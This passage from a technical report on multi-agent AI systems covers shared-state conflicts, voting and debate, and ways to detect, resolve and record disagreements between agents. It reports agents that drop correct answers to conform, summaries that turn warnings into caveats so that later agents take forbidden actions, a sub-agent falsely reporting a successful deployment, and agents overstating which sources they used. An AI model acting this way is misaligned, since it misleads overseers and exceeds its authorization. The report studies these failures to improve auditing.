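The percentages are shares of problems, not of runs. Since one run can have several problems, at most 267 of the 1,062 runs, or about a quarter, had a problem with shared state. The study does not separate silent conflicts from those an agent noticed, and a recorded problem did not always spoil the result.

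Two-thirds of the problems had other causes. For example, better merging would not have prevented a failure in which Kimi Code ran out of time. It assigned 20 sub-agents to rebuild the commands of a program for processing biological sequences, then waited for all of them to finish, even though its assumed time limit for sub-agents was longer than the time allowed for the whole task. It never reached the planned integration and final tests, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

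### When silent merging is the right choice

Database companies have a reasonable defense of automatic rules. ScyllaDB (2020), responding to Jepsen's tests, argued that last-writer-wins and CRDTs are the right compromise for the vast majority of its users' workloads because they make the database faster and more available.

Silent merging works well when operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in any order. If two agents add different labels to a document, there is nothing to decide and little reason to interrupt either agent. Silent merging is also acceptable when losing data does little harm, as with a cached value that any agent can recompute.

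Aphyr's Riak article suggests a test for whether last-writer-wins is safe. It is safe if each write gives the full, correct current state, as a backup or a new temperature reading does, but unsafe if a write changes something the writer read earlier. Coding agents mostly make the second kind of write, because they read a file, reason about it and then edit it.

Even rare conflicts can be worth preventing. At Showyou, a video service, only about 1% of follower lists had conflicts, but Aphyr still thought it worth preventing the loss of followers because users would notice it.

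Operations that commute in the database may still conflict in the real world. Suppose two agents each add an order for the last item in a warehouse. A CRDT keeps both orders on every server, regardless of which arrived first, but the warehouse can fill only one of them. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that CRDTs suit independent operations, whereas agents often rely on rules that span several resources, such as the rule that orders must not exceed stock.

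## How votes and summaries hide disagreement between agents

Two agents can conflict by giving incompatible answers to the same question, even if they never touch the same file. Suppose an orchestrator asks five agents whether geo-canary is ready for live traffic. Four find a note in shared memory that geo runs on the correct image, and answer yes. The fifth reads the canary's own settings, finds the faulty image and answers no. The engineer who starts the release wants one answer, so the orchestrator has to combine the five.

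*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, covers the usual ways of doing this. They have different effects on the fifth agent's objection.

| Procedure | The fifth agent's answer | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Loses 4–1 | Disappears, often before the count |
| Weighted vote | Wins only if its weight is large enough | Disappears, though it may affect the weight |
| Average (for numerical answers) | Shifts the result, perhaps to a figure no agent gave | Disappears |
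| Debate, then a vote | May change to match the others | Survives only in the earlier messages |
| Judge or summary | Wins, loses or becomes a caveat | Depends on what the model writes |

Even from the full tally, the engineer couldn't learn that only one agent had looked at the canary. Some software deliberately removes agents' reasons. In its experiments, *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) prompted each agent to remove "statements of agreement, disagreement, and explanations" from its response, and the agents then voted on the bare solutions.

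In a debate, agents read one another's answers and reasons and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. If the fifth agent gives in to the other four, the engineer sees a tally of 5–0 instead of 4–1, even though nobody has checked the canary again.

### Five votes from one source

Take a yes-or-no question that each of five agents answers correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

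10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If five agents are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. If all five take their answer from the same document, they are right or wrong together, and the vote is right only 60% of the time, even though it is unanimous and so looks more reliable.

| Tally | How often, if independent | Majority right, if independent | How often, with one source | Majority right, with one source |
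|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 58% | 60% | Never | – |
| 4–1 | 34% | 77% | Never | – |
| 5–0 | 9% | 88% | Always | 60% |

A unanimous vote from one source is therefore only as reliable as a 3–2 split between independent agents.

The agents' read sets would distinguish the two cases. If all five contain the same version of one document and nothing else relevant, the five votes provide no more evidence than one. Different documents can still share an origin, as when two news articles repeat one press release, so an investigator also needs to know where each document came from. Message times show whether any agent saw another's answer before giving its own. The model versions matter too, because five copies of one model may misread five documents in the same way.

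Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested an OpenAI model, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on 1,189 questions about whether some event had happened, giving each model the same search results. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. The experiment can't separate the effect of shared evidence from that of similar training.

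*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) converts such correlations into an effective number of independent voters. For three agents whose correctness has correlation ρ, this number is 3 / (1 + 2ρ). It equals 3 when their errors are independent and 1 when the agents always succeed or fail together. Kota's correlations average about 0.6, which gives roughly 1.4 voters. A team can calculate this number for its own agents only if it has stored each agent's answers to questions whose correct answers were later established.

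### Whether debate beats a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of discussion. They had five copies of a small model answer seven sets of questions and compared a vote on the first answers with nine debate setups. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
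| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's whole advantage comes from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the best debate scored 76%. On the other six sets they were nearly equal, with the vote at 73.2% and the best debate at 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads when arithmetic is excluded, by 69.7% to 67.4%.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion might not help. In their model, an agent's belief works like a tally of answers. Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 3/5. It reads the answer of a peer with the same beliefs and adds one to its count for that answer. If the peer is right, the agent's probability of answering correctly rises to 4/6, and if the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. The expected probability is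 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A single debate can make the agents more or less accurate, but on average they are no more accurate than before.

This result depends on the assumption that agents count answers without judging the arguments, so that a correct argument is no more persuasive than a wrong one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat the first vote under different assumptions. Kota suggests that debate suits problems like arithmetic, where agents can check each step, but Choi and colleagues found that Qwen's debates did worst on arithmetic.

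Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three sets of questions. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations, although many of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest fall was from 40% to 28%, and the largest rise was 5.6 percentage points.

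Kota's debates did much worse than the vote, at 76.1% against 82.9%. Kota blames confidently wrong models for talking correct ones out of their answers, but judging by the stored first answers, this was at most part of the cause. Only 88 answers changed during discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Even if all 45 had made a correct group result wrong and none of the 43 had helped, the score would have fallen by less than 4 points. The rest of the gap must have existed before the agents read one another's answers.

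Other results favor debate. Batra and colleagues found that debate improved on the first vote by 0.5 to 1.2 points with three open-weight models, though the smallest gain was statistically inconclusive. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) reports that consensus generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting clearly won for models with about 8 billion. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that a debate with a weighted vote scored 54.04% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against 52.53% for a plain vote. Those percentages fit a set of 198 questions, where the difference is three answers. A plain vote is hard to beat with small models, and the evidence for debate comes mainly from larger models and more careful designs.

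### Agents that abandon correct answers

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) measured how often an agent gives up a correct answer under pressure. The agent first answered a factual question alone. Three scripted peers then asserted the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again. It adopted the wrong answer in 8% of cases with Qwen3.5-4B, 25% with Gemma-4-E4B, 39% with Qwen3.6-27B and 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's first answer from its context, the figure for Qwen3.5-4B rose to 89%.

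Each question had an unstated middle step, such as identifying Spain in order to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activations and often found the original middle step in agents that had just repeated their peers' answer. This is a reason not to treat every change of answer as persuasion, although it doesn't prove that the agents privately held to their first answer, since the question alone can trigger the middle step.

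Allies help some models more than others. In tests with seven peers, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time with no ally and 0.2% with five. Smaller models mostly held out only once the wrong answer had nearly lost its majority. Wynn and colleagues likewise found that agents were most likely to drop a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers didn't fix this.

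Agreement reached through debate carries little information. Batra and colleagues compared debating agents with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate increased the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone.

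### How often a correct minority loses

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After two rounds of discussion, the agents still split 2–1 on 686 questions (39.1%). The dissenter was right on 175 of these, so the majority vote overruled a correct agent on about one in ten of all the questions.

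Medical systems often have a model write the group's conclusion instead of counting votes. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases from six such systems. A wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority in 5.1% of cases. The rate was about 4% when the model first combined the agents' views and 17–19% in later rounds, perhaps because harder cases are more likely to reach those rounds. In one case, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the conclusion followed two agents that read them as normal. A language model audited the cases. Compared with 400 expert judgments, it raised 48 false alarms and missed six failures, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

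Unanimous answers can also hide disagreement. In another case, three specialist agents chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The model that combined their views described this as a difference in terminology.

### Warnings that become caveats

The failures listed in MAST include ignoring input from other agents. A softened warning is harder to spot than an ignored one because the next agent's input still mentions the problem. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a reviewing agent finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff to the next agent describes the missing approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway.

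Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 tests of this kind with six model configurations, all starting from a correctly identified problem. When the software passed the reviewer's finding on unchanged, every warning survived and no agent chose a forbidden action. Repeated summarizing weakened or lost 97.2% of warnings, and 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Handoffs that deferred the problem to someone else weakened fewer warnings (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8% of runs). These rates don't show how often ordinary systems fail, because the researchers designed the handoffs to make warnings harder to preserve and told the last agent to treat caveats as non-binding.

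They also tested a repair on 64 weakened handoffs, adding four facts to each: that the action must stop, what condition would release it, who could approve it, and what the agent could do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorization worked nearly as well, at 1.6%, but the handoffs remained as misleading as before, which a team that looked only at the final action would have missed.

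Related studies found similar losses. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports that summaries between agents tend to keep private facts and drop the rules about who may see them. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models lost knowledge in handoffs, mostly when one agent summarized another's summary.

An orchestrator can also believe the wrong sub-agent. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 computer tasks with contradictory reports. In one scenario, a sub-agent relies on an outdated cache and reports a successful deployment while the live dashboard shows failures. Weaker models tended to follow the misleading report, but stronger ones checked the dashboard. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 28.7% of tasks. That figure understates how often it found the truth, because a pass also required closing steps such as releasing shared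 locks.

### A record of the disagreement

The orchestrator should save each agent's answer, reasons and sources before any discussion starts. For every later change, it should save the messages the agent had just read. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for those messages, because the agent may have settled on its new answer before explaining it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answer, after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning. Between 49% and 65% already gave their final answer, compared with 13–35% of agents that changed their answer while working alone.

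For the canary question, the record might look like this:

| Agent | First answer | Source | Read before answering again | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Memory note about geo | Agent 5's objection | Yes |
| 5 | No | geo-canary's settings | Agent 2's message that geo is repaired | Yes |

The record should also give both tallies (4–1, then 5–0), the rule that produced the result, and the fifth agent's objection in its original words. The engineer could then see that four votes were based on one note about a different deployment, and that the fifth agent changed its answer after a message that didn't mention the canary's image.

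### Which disagreements to show

One objection to reading every dissent is that nobody has time and most dissents are wrong. In the debates that He and colleagues ran, the dissenter was mistaken in 511 of 686 splits. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, overturned 70 wrong majorities but also 94 that He and colleagues count as right.

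This is a good argument against showing every dissent, but not against storing them all. He and colleagues needed the debate logs to train a small statistical model, which used features such as how often agents endorsed each side and whether the dissenter offered new arguments. The model made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a gain of 1.7 points. That is probably an overestimate because they tuned its thresholds on the same questions. With one threshold for all question sets, the gain was 1.1 points.

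Disagreement between first answers is a useful warning sign. In Kota's vote, the majority was right on 88.3% of the 978 unanimous questions and 57.8% of the 211 split ones. Confidence helped identify correct answers only when the agents agreed. Unanimous answers with above-median confidence were right 97.9% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other unanimous answers. But the unanimous answers included 114 errors and the split ones 89, so a reader who checked only the splits would have missed more than half of the mistakes.

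Discussion between agents can hide an initial disagreement that would have warned that their answer may be wrong. In Kota's debates, groups that agreed from the start were right on 80.2% of 1,002 questions. Groups that agreed only after discussion were right on 56.9% of 58 questions, barely better than the 52.7% for groups that never agreed. Both kinds of agreement end in a 3–0 vote, so only the agents' first answers can be used to tell them apart.

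## Detecting that two agents' actions conflict

Once a system has stored two agents' answers, anyone can compare them and see that they disagree. Conflicting changes to shared state are harder to notice, because each change looks normal on its own.

### Why clock times are not enough

In an example from Yang and colleagues, Agent A sends a plan to its teammates, Agent B sends a correction, and Agent C starts work on the original plan before the correction reaches it. Suppose the logs record B's correction at 10:00:00 and C's start at 10:00:02. An investigator who sorts the entries by time may conclude that C ignored the correction, when C had not yet received it. Clock drift makes this problem worse, but perfect clocks wouldn't solve it. The investigator needs to know whether information about one action could have reached the agent that took the other before it acted.

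The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined this relation in 1978. One event "happened before" another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The same process (here, the same agent) produced both events, in that order.
- One event is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from one event to the other.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, regardless of their clock times. B's correction and C's start are concurrent in this sense. For agents that share files, saving a file that another agent later reads counts as sending a message. The happened-before relation shows only that one event could have influenced another, since an agent can receive a message and ignore it.

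A version vector applies the same idea to copies of a file. It has one counter per agent, and each agent adds one to its own counter when it saves a change. In this example, the first number counts A's changes and the second counts B's.

| Event | Version vector |
|---|---|
| A and B each copy the file | (0,0) |
| A saves a change to its copy | (1,0) |
| B saves a change to its copy without having seen A's | (0,1) |

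One version includes another if none of its counters is lower. Here (1,0) has the higher first counter and (0,1) has the higher second counter, so neither includes the other and the writes were concurrent. If B had read A's version before editing, B would have saved (1,1), which includes (1,0), and there would be nothing to reconcile. If A later combines the versions, it takes the higher value of each counter and adds one to its own counter, giving (2,1).

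This works only if each agent has its own counter. If A and B share an account with a single counter, both save "version 1", and two different files appear to be the same version.

A simpler clock is enough when every agent writes through one server. In Khan's model, all operations go into a single append-only log, and the log's length serves as the clock. If an agent read shared state when the log had 40 entries and writes when it has 43, the three entries added in between are the only operations it could have missed.

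Version vectors compare versions of the same item, so they would not have revealed the canary conflict, in which each item had only one writer.

### Three kinds of dependency

To find conflicts that span several items, the software has to track reads as well as writes. Lyu and colleagues use the standard classification from database theory, which distinguishes three ways one agent's operation can depend on another's.

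| Dependency | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write–write | Two agents write the same item | Two agents each save `utils.py` |
| Write–read | One agent reads what another wrote | A's closing check lists the canary that B created |
| Read–write | One agent changes what another has already read | A repairs geo's image after B has read it |

Each dependency limits which agent could have run first if the two had run one at a time with the same result. B read the faulty image, so B would have had to run before A. But A's first list did not contain the canary, so A would have had to run before B, and no order satisfies both conditions.

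An investigator can draw these conditions as a graph, with an arrow from the agent that must come first to the agent that must come second. If the arrows form no loop, the run was equivalent to running the agents one at a time in some order, but if they do form a loop, it may not have been. In the canary case, both conditions come from read–write dependencies, so an investigator with a complete record of writes but no record of reads could not have found the loop.

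### Checking what an agent has read

Software can also check for conflicts during the run. Before accepting a write, it compares the version of each item in the agent's read set with the current version. If any differ, the data has changed since the agent read it, so the software rejects the write and the agent has to read again. The table shows this check for each write in the canary case.

| Time | Write | Recorded reads | Changed since? | Result |
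|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary | geo's image | No | Accepted |
| 8.2 s | A repairs three deployments | Those three deployments | No | Accepted |
| 8.2 s | The same repair | The list of all deployments | Yes, geo-canary is new | Refused |

B's write passes, and so does A's if the software recorded only the three deployments that A then repaired. A's write fails only if the software treated A's listing as a read of the whole set, because the set has since grown. A would then have to list the deployments again and would find the canary as a fourth mismatch.

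A read set should therefore include the condition of every search or listing, such as "all deployments in the cluster" or "all files that mention `f_A`", as well as the items it returned. Database engineers call this a predicate read, and they call a new item that meets the condition a phantom. Mraz and colleagues suggest treating agents' searches as predicate reads. The software can rerun the search before accepting the write, or keep a version number for the whole collection that increases with every addition or removal. Searches that return nothing should be included too, because an agent that searches for uses of a function, finds none and deletes the function has relied on the empty result.

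The timing of the check also affects which agent fails it. Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case with a check at the end of each agent's task. A finished first and passed. B then failed because A had changed three deployments since B surveyed the whole cluster at the start of its task. This check catches B's stale read, but on a live cluster the faulty canary already exists by then.

### False alarms

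Agents tend to search whole repositories and list everything in a cluster, so a strict check will often flag changes that don't matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database. One operation promoted a validated data snapshot. Before the promotion took effect, another program changed either something harmless, such as an audit field, or something important, such as the validation result.

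A check of version numbers blocked every unsafe write, but it also blocked 80% of the writes in 1,600 cases where the change was harmless. That percentage depends on the mix of cases, because such a check blocks a write after any change to the database row it covers. A check of the action's conditions (the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it, and policy allows the promotion) blocked the same unsafe writes and none of the harmless ones. However, it missed all five extra hazards that the researchers had left out of its conditions.

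The check and the write also have to happen as one step. When the software checked first and wrote afterward, and the researchers timed the other program's change to fall in between, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check.

The version number should come from the software's record of the read. When Zheng and colleagues instead used the number that the model put in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, while none did with the software's record. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If the wrong number happened to match the new version, the write went through.

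### Rebuilding read sets from web requests

*S-Bus*, published in May 2026, describes a server that works out each agent's read set from its web requests, so the agents don't have to declare anything. It works as follows:

1. The server stores shared state as named items, each with a version number.
2. An agent fetches an item with an ordinary web request that includes the agent's name. The server adds the item and its version to that agent's log before it replies.
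3. When the agent submits a change, the server holds back other writes and compares the versions in the log with the current ones.
4. If another item in the log has changed, the server refuses the write, and the agent fetches the new version and tries again. Otherwise the server saves the change and raises the version number of the item the agent wrote.

In the paper's example, one agent reads version 3 of a database schema, which specifies PostgreSQL, and starts writing a script for it. Another agent then switches the schema to SQLite, creating version 4. The server rejects the script because the first agent's log still contains version 3. Comparing versions of the script would not have caught the conflict, because no other agent had edited it.

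The main test had four agents design a data pipeline. Each agent wrote one component and read all four. With the check turned off, agents made 590 of 639 commits after something they had read had changed. The rate was close to 92% in all eight subject areas, largely because the test was designed so that all four agents kept changing components that the others were reading. With the check on, the figure was 0 of 638. The server refuses exactly the commits that this measure counts, so the zero confirms only that the server worked as intended.

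The experiment did not measure whether the 590 commits made the designs worse. In a separate test on coding tasks, a model rated the agents' output coherent in all 600 runs, with or without the check. A commit based on an old version is therefore a reason to look for an error, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

The same method would have missed the canary conflict because S-Bus does not track searches, and a newly created item is not in any agent's log.

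Its record of ordinary reads also has gaps. In another coding workload, only 26.1% of reads appeared as web requests in the step where the agent used the information, and the share ranged from 16% to 49% across task types. The paper describes the remaining reads inconsistently, in one place as items the agent had not fetched in that step and in another as items it had not fetched in the whole session. The first description fits better with the finding that the log, because it keeps earlier fetches, contained 99.8% of the items agents said they had used over a session.

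However, agents do not reliably report what they used. On a sample of 400 cases, a model judge found that 32% of the uses that agents claimed were not real, and a human annotator put the figure at 49%. If the log contains 99.8% of the items that agents claimed, it must also contain nearly all of the claimed items that they really used, so these figures do not support the conclusion in *S-Bus* that the log's true coverage must be below 70%. The more serious uncertainty is about items that agents used but did not mention. Overreporting is still a problem for a system that asks agents to declare their own read sets, because a change to an item that an agent declared but did not use would raise a false alarm.

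### Conflicts that pass the check

The server's log records what it delivered to an agent, but not which copy the agent relied on. In one S-Bus experiment, an agent stopped fetching an item after the fifth step and worked from a copy from the start of the run. It submitted its changes under the current version number, so they passed the version check.

Old information can also arrive through other agents. Suppose B had sent geo's faulty image to a third agent in a message, and that agent had created the canary. The third agent's read set would not include geo. To catch this, the software has to attach B's read set to the message and add it to the recipient's. Khan tested a runtime that follows such chains. In all 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan, the runtime prevented later work from depending on that plan. The check also has to cover agents that only read and report.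 A version that skipped them left a 3% rate of undetected stale results on one workload.

Agents can also make incompatible plans even when their information is fully up to date. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that added different features to the same program and could exchange messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Those models date from 2025, so current agents may do better.

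The researchers also read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if it had not been told. A record of delivered messages would show that the second agent had received the explanation, but a version check would not detect the problem.

Code can also merge cleanly and contradict itself. In an example from Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, one agent speeds up a shop's price lookup by keeping recent prices in a cache. It also changes the existing update function so that a new price clears the old one from the cache. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change works alone, but the combined program can return an old price:

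```
get_price("lamp")            # 100, now also in the cache
bulk_update({"lamp": 80})    # the cache still holds 100
get_price("lamp")            # 100 instead of 80
```

A read-set check would flag these changes if the second agent had read the file the first one changed. But it would also flag a corrected spelling mistake in that file, so someone would still have to work out which warnings matter.

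### Trial merges and type checks

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) divides conflicts between code changes into three types. Textual conflicts stop the merge. In a build conflict, the merged code fails to compile or fails automated analysis. In a semantic conflict, the merged code compiles but behaves wrongly.

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) reports that a trial merge in Git takes a median of 0.02 seconds, which is fast enough for a team to test every merge for textual conflicts. Comparing lists of edited files is a poor substitute. Of the 167 textual conflicts between agents' pull requests in the study, 79 involved no file that both agents had edited. The pull requests had started from different points in the project's history, so a merge also had to combine earlier changes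 that neither agent had made. A model given only the file lists caught 92% of the conflicts with a shared file but only 2 of the other 79.

Automated analysis can find some mismatches without running the code. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different parts of the same class, whose functions share data, telling one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look up values by name. A program that compared their code's structure flagged 62.9% of the combinations that failed most of their tests, and 75% of its warnings were correct. When the agents had detailed specifications, only 43.5% of warnings were correct, because many of the differences it found were harmless. When they had only function signatures, 96.7% were correct. The program could not detect a conflict when both agents used dictionaries but chose different names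 for the same value.

### Tests and model reviewers

Xia and colleagues test for semantic conflicts by running the same full set of tests on each change alone and then on the two combined. They count only the tests that pass with each change alone and fail with both. They discard any edits the agents made to the tests, which guards against the kind of error in the Django fixture. They run both tasks' tests on each change alone because a change may break the other task's tests by itself. In an earlier version of the study, they ran both sets of tests only on the combined code and wrongly blamed such failures on the combination.

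With the corrected method, the researchers found a conflict in 105 of 108 runs where a scripted change altered a function that the agent's code had to use. In 834 runs on pairs of real, reviewed changes to Django, they found one conflict. Neither result shows how often agents' unreviewed changes conflict, because the researchers built the scripted cases to fail, and development and review may already have removed conflicts from the real changes.

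Tests can find only the faults they exercise. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a main agent that rechecked nearly every change to shared code, but mostly with stored inputs. In 11 periods after such changes, a broad recheck showed no difference while hidden tests were failing. Those periods accounted for 54% of the tests lost after changes to shared code.

A model can also review the combined code for conflicts. Lyu and colleagues expect this to fail in most cases, because the reviewer has to guess from the code why each agent made its changes, but they give no error rate. Their own system, CoAgent, gives the model an easier task. It notifies an agent when something the agent has read changes, and the agent only has to decide whether the change affects its own work. Agents using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, misjudged this in 5 of 100 trials.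 Lyu and colleagues designed every trial to contain a real conflict, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents would make unnecessary repairs after harmless changes.

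## Resolving conflicts so that the decision can be traced

A rule, an agent or a person has to decide what happens to competing changes once software has detected a conflict. An investigator can trace that decision only if the system stores both the decision and the rejected changes.

### The conflict record

Suppose the checkout service of an online shop waits 30 seconds for the payment provider to reply before it gives up. Luis asks an agent called latency-tuner to shorten the waits at checkout, and it lowers the limit to 10 seconds. Mei has asked another agent, payment-fixer, to stop payments from failing, and two minutes later it tries to raise the limit to 60 seconds. Both agents had read the value 30. A complete record of the conflict might look like this:

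| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | `payment_timeout` in `checkout.yaml`, 30 seconds in version 14 |
| Action by latency-tuner, instance 7, for Luis | 30 to 10 seconds at 10:02, saved as version 15 |
| What latency-tuner had read | Version 14 and a dashboard of checkout times |
| Action by payment-fixer, instance 3, for Mei | 30 to 60 seconds at 10:04, refused because version 14 was out of date |
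| What payment-fixer had read | Version 14 and the provider's notice that replies can take 45 seconds |
| Rule or decider | No rule applied. Dana, who runs the checkout team, chose 60 because the limit has to exceed 45 seconds |
| Outcome | 60 seconds from 10:22, saved as version 16 |
| Losing action | In force from 10:02 to 10:22, when 31 payments timed out. Version 15 kept |
| Notices sent | Both agents at 10:22, Luis and Mei at 10:23 |

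The read sets show that neither agent knowingly overruled the other. If payment-fixer had read version 15 and still asked for 60 seconds, the two values would be the same, but the override would have been deliberate, and an investigator would want to know why payment-fixer had ignored the new limit.

The entry for the losing action covers its effects as well as its text, because restoring the file doesn't undo the 31 failed payments, and someone may have to contact the affected customers. The notices matter because latency-tuner's context still contains a 10-second limit, and without a notice it could base more work on that number or tell Luis that the limit is still in place.

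The record should also link to both agents' instructions and traces, because a reviewer who sees only the numbers 10 and 60 would have to guess what each agent was trying to achieve.

### Procedures and the records they leave

Developers can choose among several ways of settling a conflict. None of them produces the whole record above by default.

| Procedure | Who decides | What it can record | When it fits |
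|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping both versions | Whoever reads the item next | Both versions, until someone merges them | Writers must never wait, and a reader can combine the versions |
| Checks and merges written in advance | The writer, before any conflict | The check, the alternatives and the one applied | The writer can foresee the conflict and list acceptable outcomes |
| Merge commit | Whoever makes the merge | Both sides, their common ancestor and the result | Agents can work on separate copies of the files |
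| Locking | Whoever gets the lock, then the next in line | Who held the lock and who waited | Short steps, especially ones that nobody can undo |
| Rejection with retry | Whoever saves first, then the rejected agent | The refused change and the outdated version behind it | Steps that are cheap to repeat |
| Notifying the affected agent | The notified agent | The change, the notice and the repair | Long tasks in which a conflict affects only a small part |
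| Referral to a person | That person | The options, the evidence and the reason | Conflicting goals, and actions with serious or permanent effects |

Amazon built the database Dynamo so that customers could add items to their shopping carts even while servers were failing. When two versions of a cart each contain a change that the other lacks, Dynamo keeps both and returns them to the next program that reads the cart, according to All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007). That program combines the two versions and saves the result as their successor.

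The cart service never loses an added item this way, but deleted items can reappear. Suppose a cart contains a book and a pen. One version removes the pen, and the other adds a lamp. A program that keeps every item in either version will produce a cart with all three, including the deleted pen.

Dynamo uses version vectors to recognize conflicting versions, but their counters belong to the servers that handled the writes, so they don't identify the customer or program behind each change. Dynamo can also discard the two old versions after the merge. A team that wants a record of the conflict therefore has to store an author with every version and copy both versions before a program merges them.

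During one 24-hour period, 99.94% of requests to the cart service returned a single version. (The shares given for two, three and four versions total only about 0.001%, which leaves most of the other 0.06% unexplained.) All Things Distributed attributes increases in the number of conflicting versions to many programs writing at once, usually because of busy automated clients and rarely because of people. Conflicts should therefore be more common in a system full of agents than in Amazon's carts.

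Keeping both versions would not work for the payment limit, because the checkout service needs one number and has no sensible way to combine 10 and 60.

Bayou, a storage system that researchers at Xerox built in the 1990s, let the writer decide in advance how to resolve a conflict. Each write contained a change, a check, and a merge procedure, a small program that the server ran if the check failed. For example, a user books a room for 1:30 p.m. The check looks for overlapping meetings. If it finds one, the merge procedure tries 3:00 the same afternoon and then 9:30 the next morning. If neither time is free, it writes the request to an error log so that a person can deal with it.

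An agent could attach similar instructions to its changes. For example, payment-fixer could specify that if the limit is no longer 30 seconds, the server should keep the larger value. Anyone inspecting the write could then see the rule that settled the conflict. But Bayou's servers eventually discarded old writes from their logs, so an investigator would need a permanent copy.

Bayou's merge procedures could use only the stored data and their own contents, so every server reached the same result. A model's merges are much less repeatable. In a test reported in *S-Bus*, GPT-4o-mini merged each of 45 pairs of conflicting texts twice. For two-thirds of the pairs, the two merges had less than 60% of their words in common. A record of a model's merge needs to include the exact output, because nobody can reliably recreate it from the inputs.

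Git leaves a better record than most databases. When a merge stops at a conflict, Git keeps three versions of the file, the common ancestor and one from each side, according to an older edition of its manual. It can also show the original text alongside the competing versions, which sometimes suggests a better resolution, according to Git's documentation. The finished merge is a commit whose parents are the commits it combined. There are normally two parents, but Git allows more, so one merge can join the work of several agents. Anyone can follow the parents back to each side's text and author.

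The merge commit doesn't give the reason for the choice unless its author writes it in the message. If the author abandons the merge, no commit shows that there was a conflict.

Locking and rejection determine the order of changes, but not which change is right. If latency-tuner had locked the file, payment-fixer would have waited and read the new limit of 10 seconds, but it might still have written 60. A rejected agent can also overwrite the new value when it retries. In both cases, the last agent to write has read the value it is replacing, and the log can show that it did.

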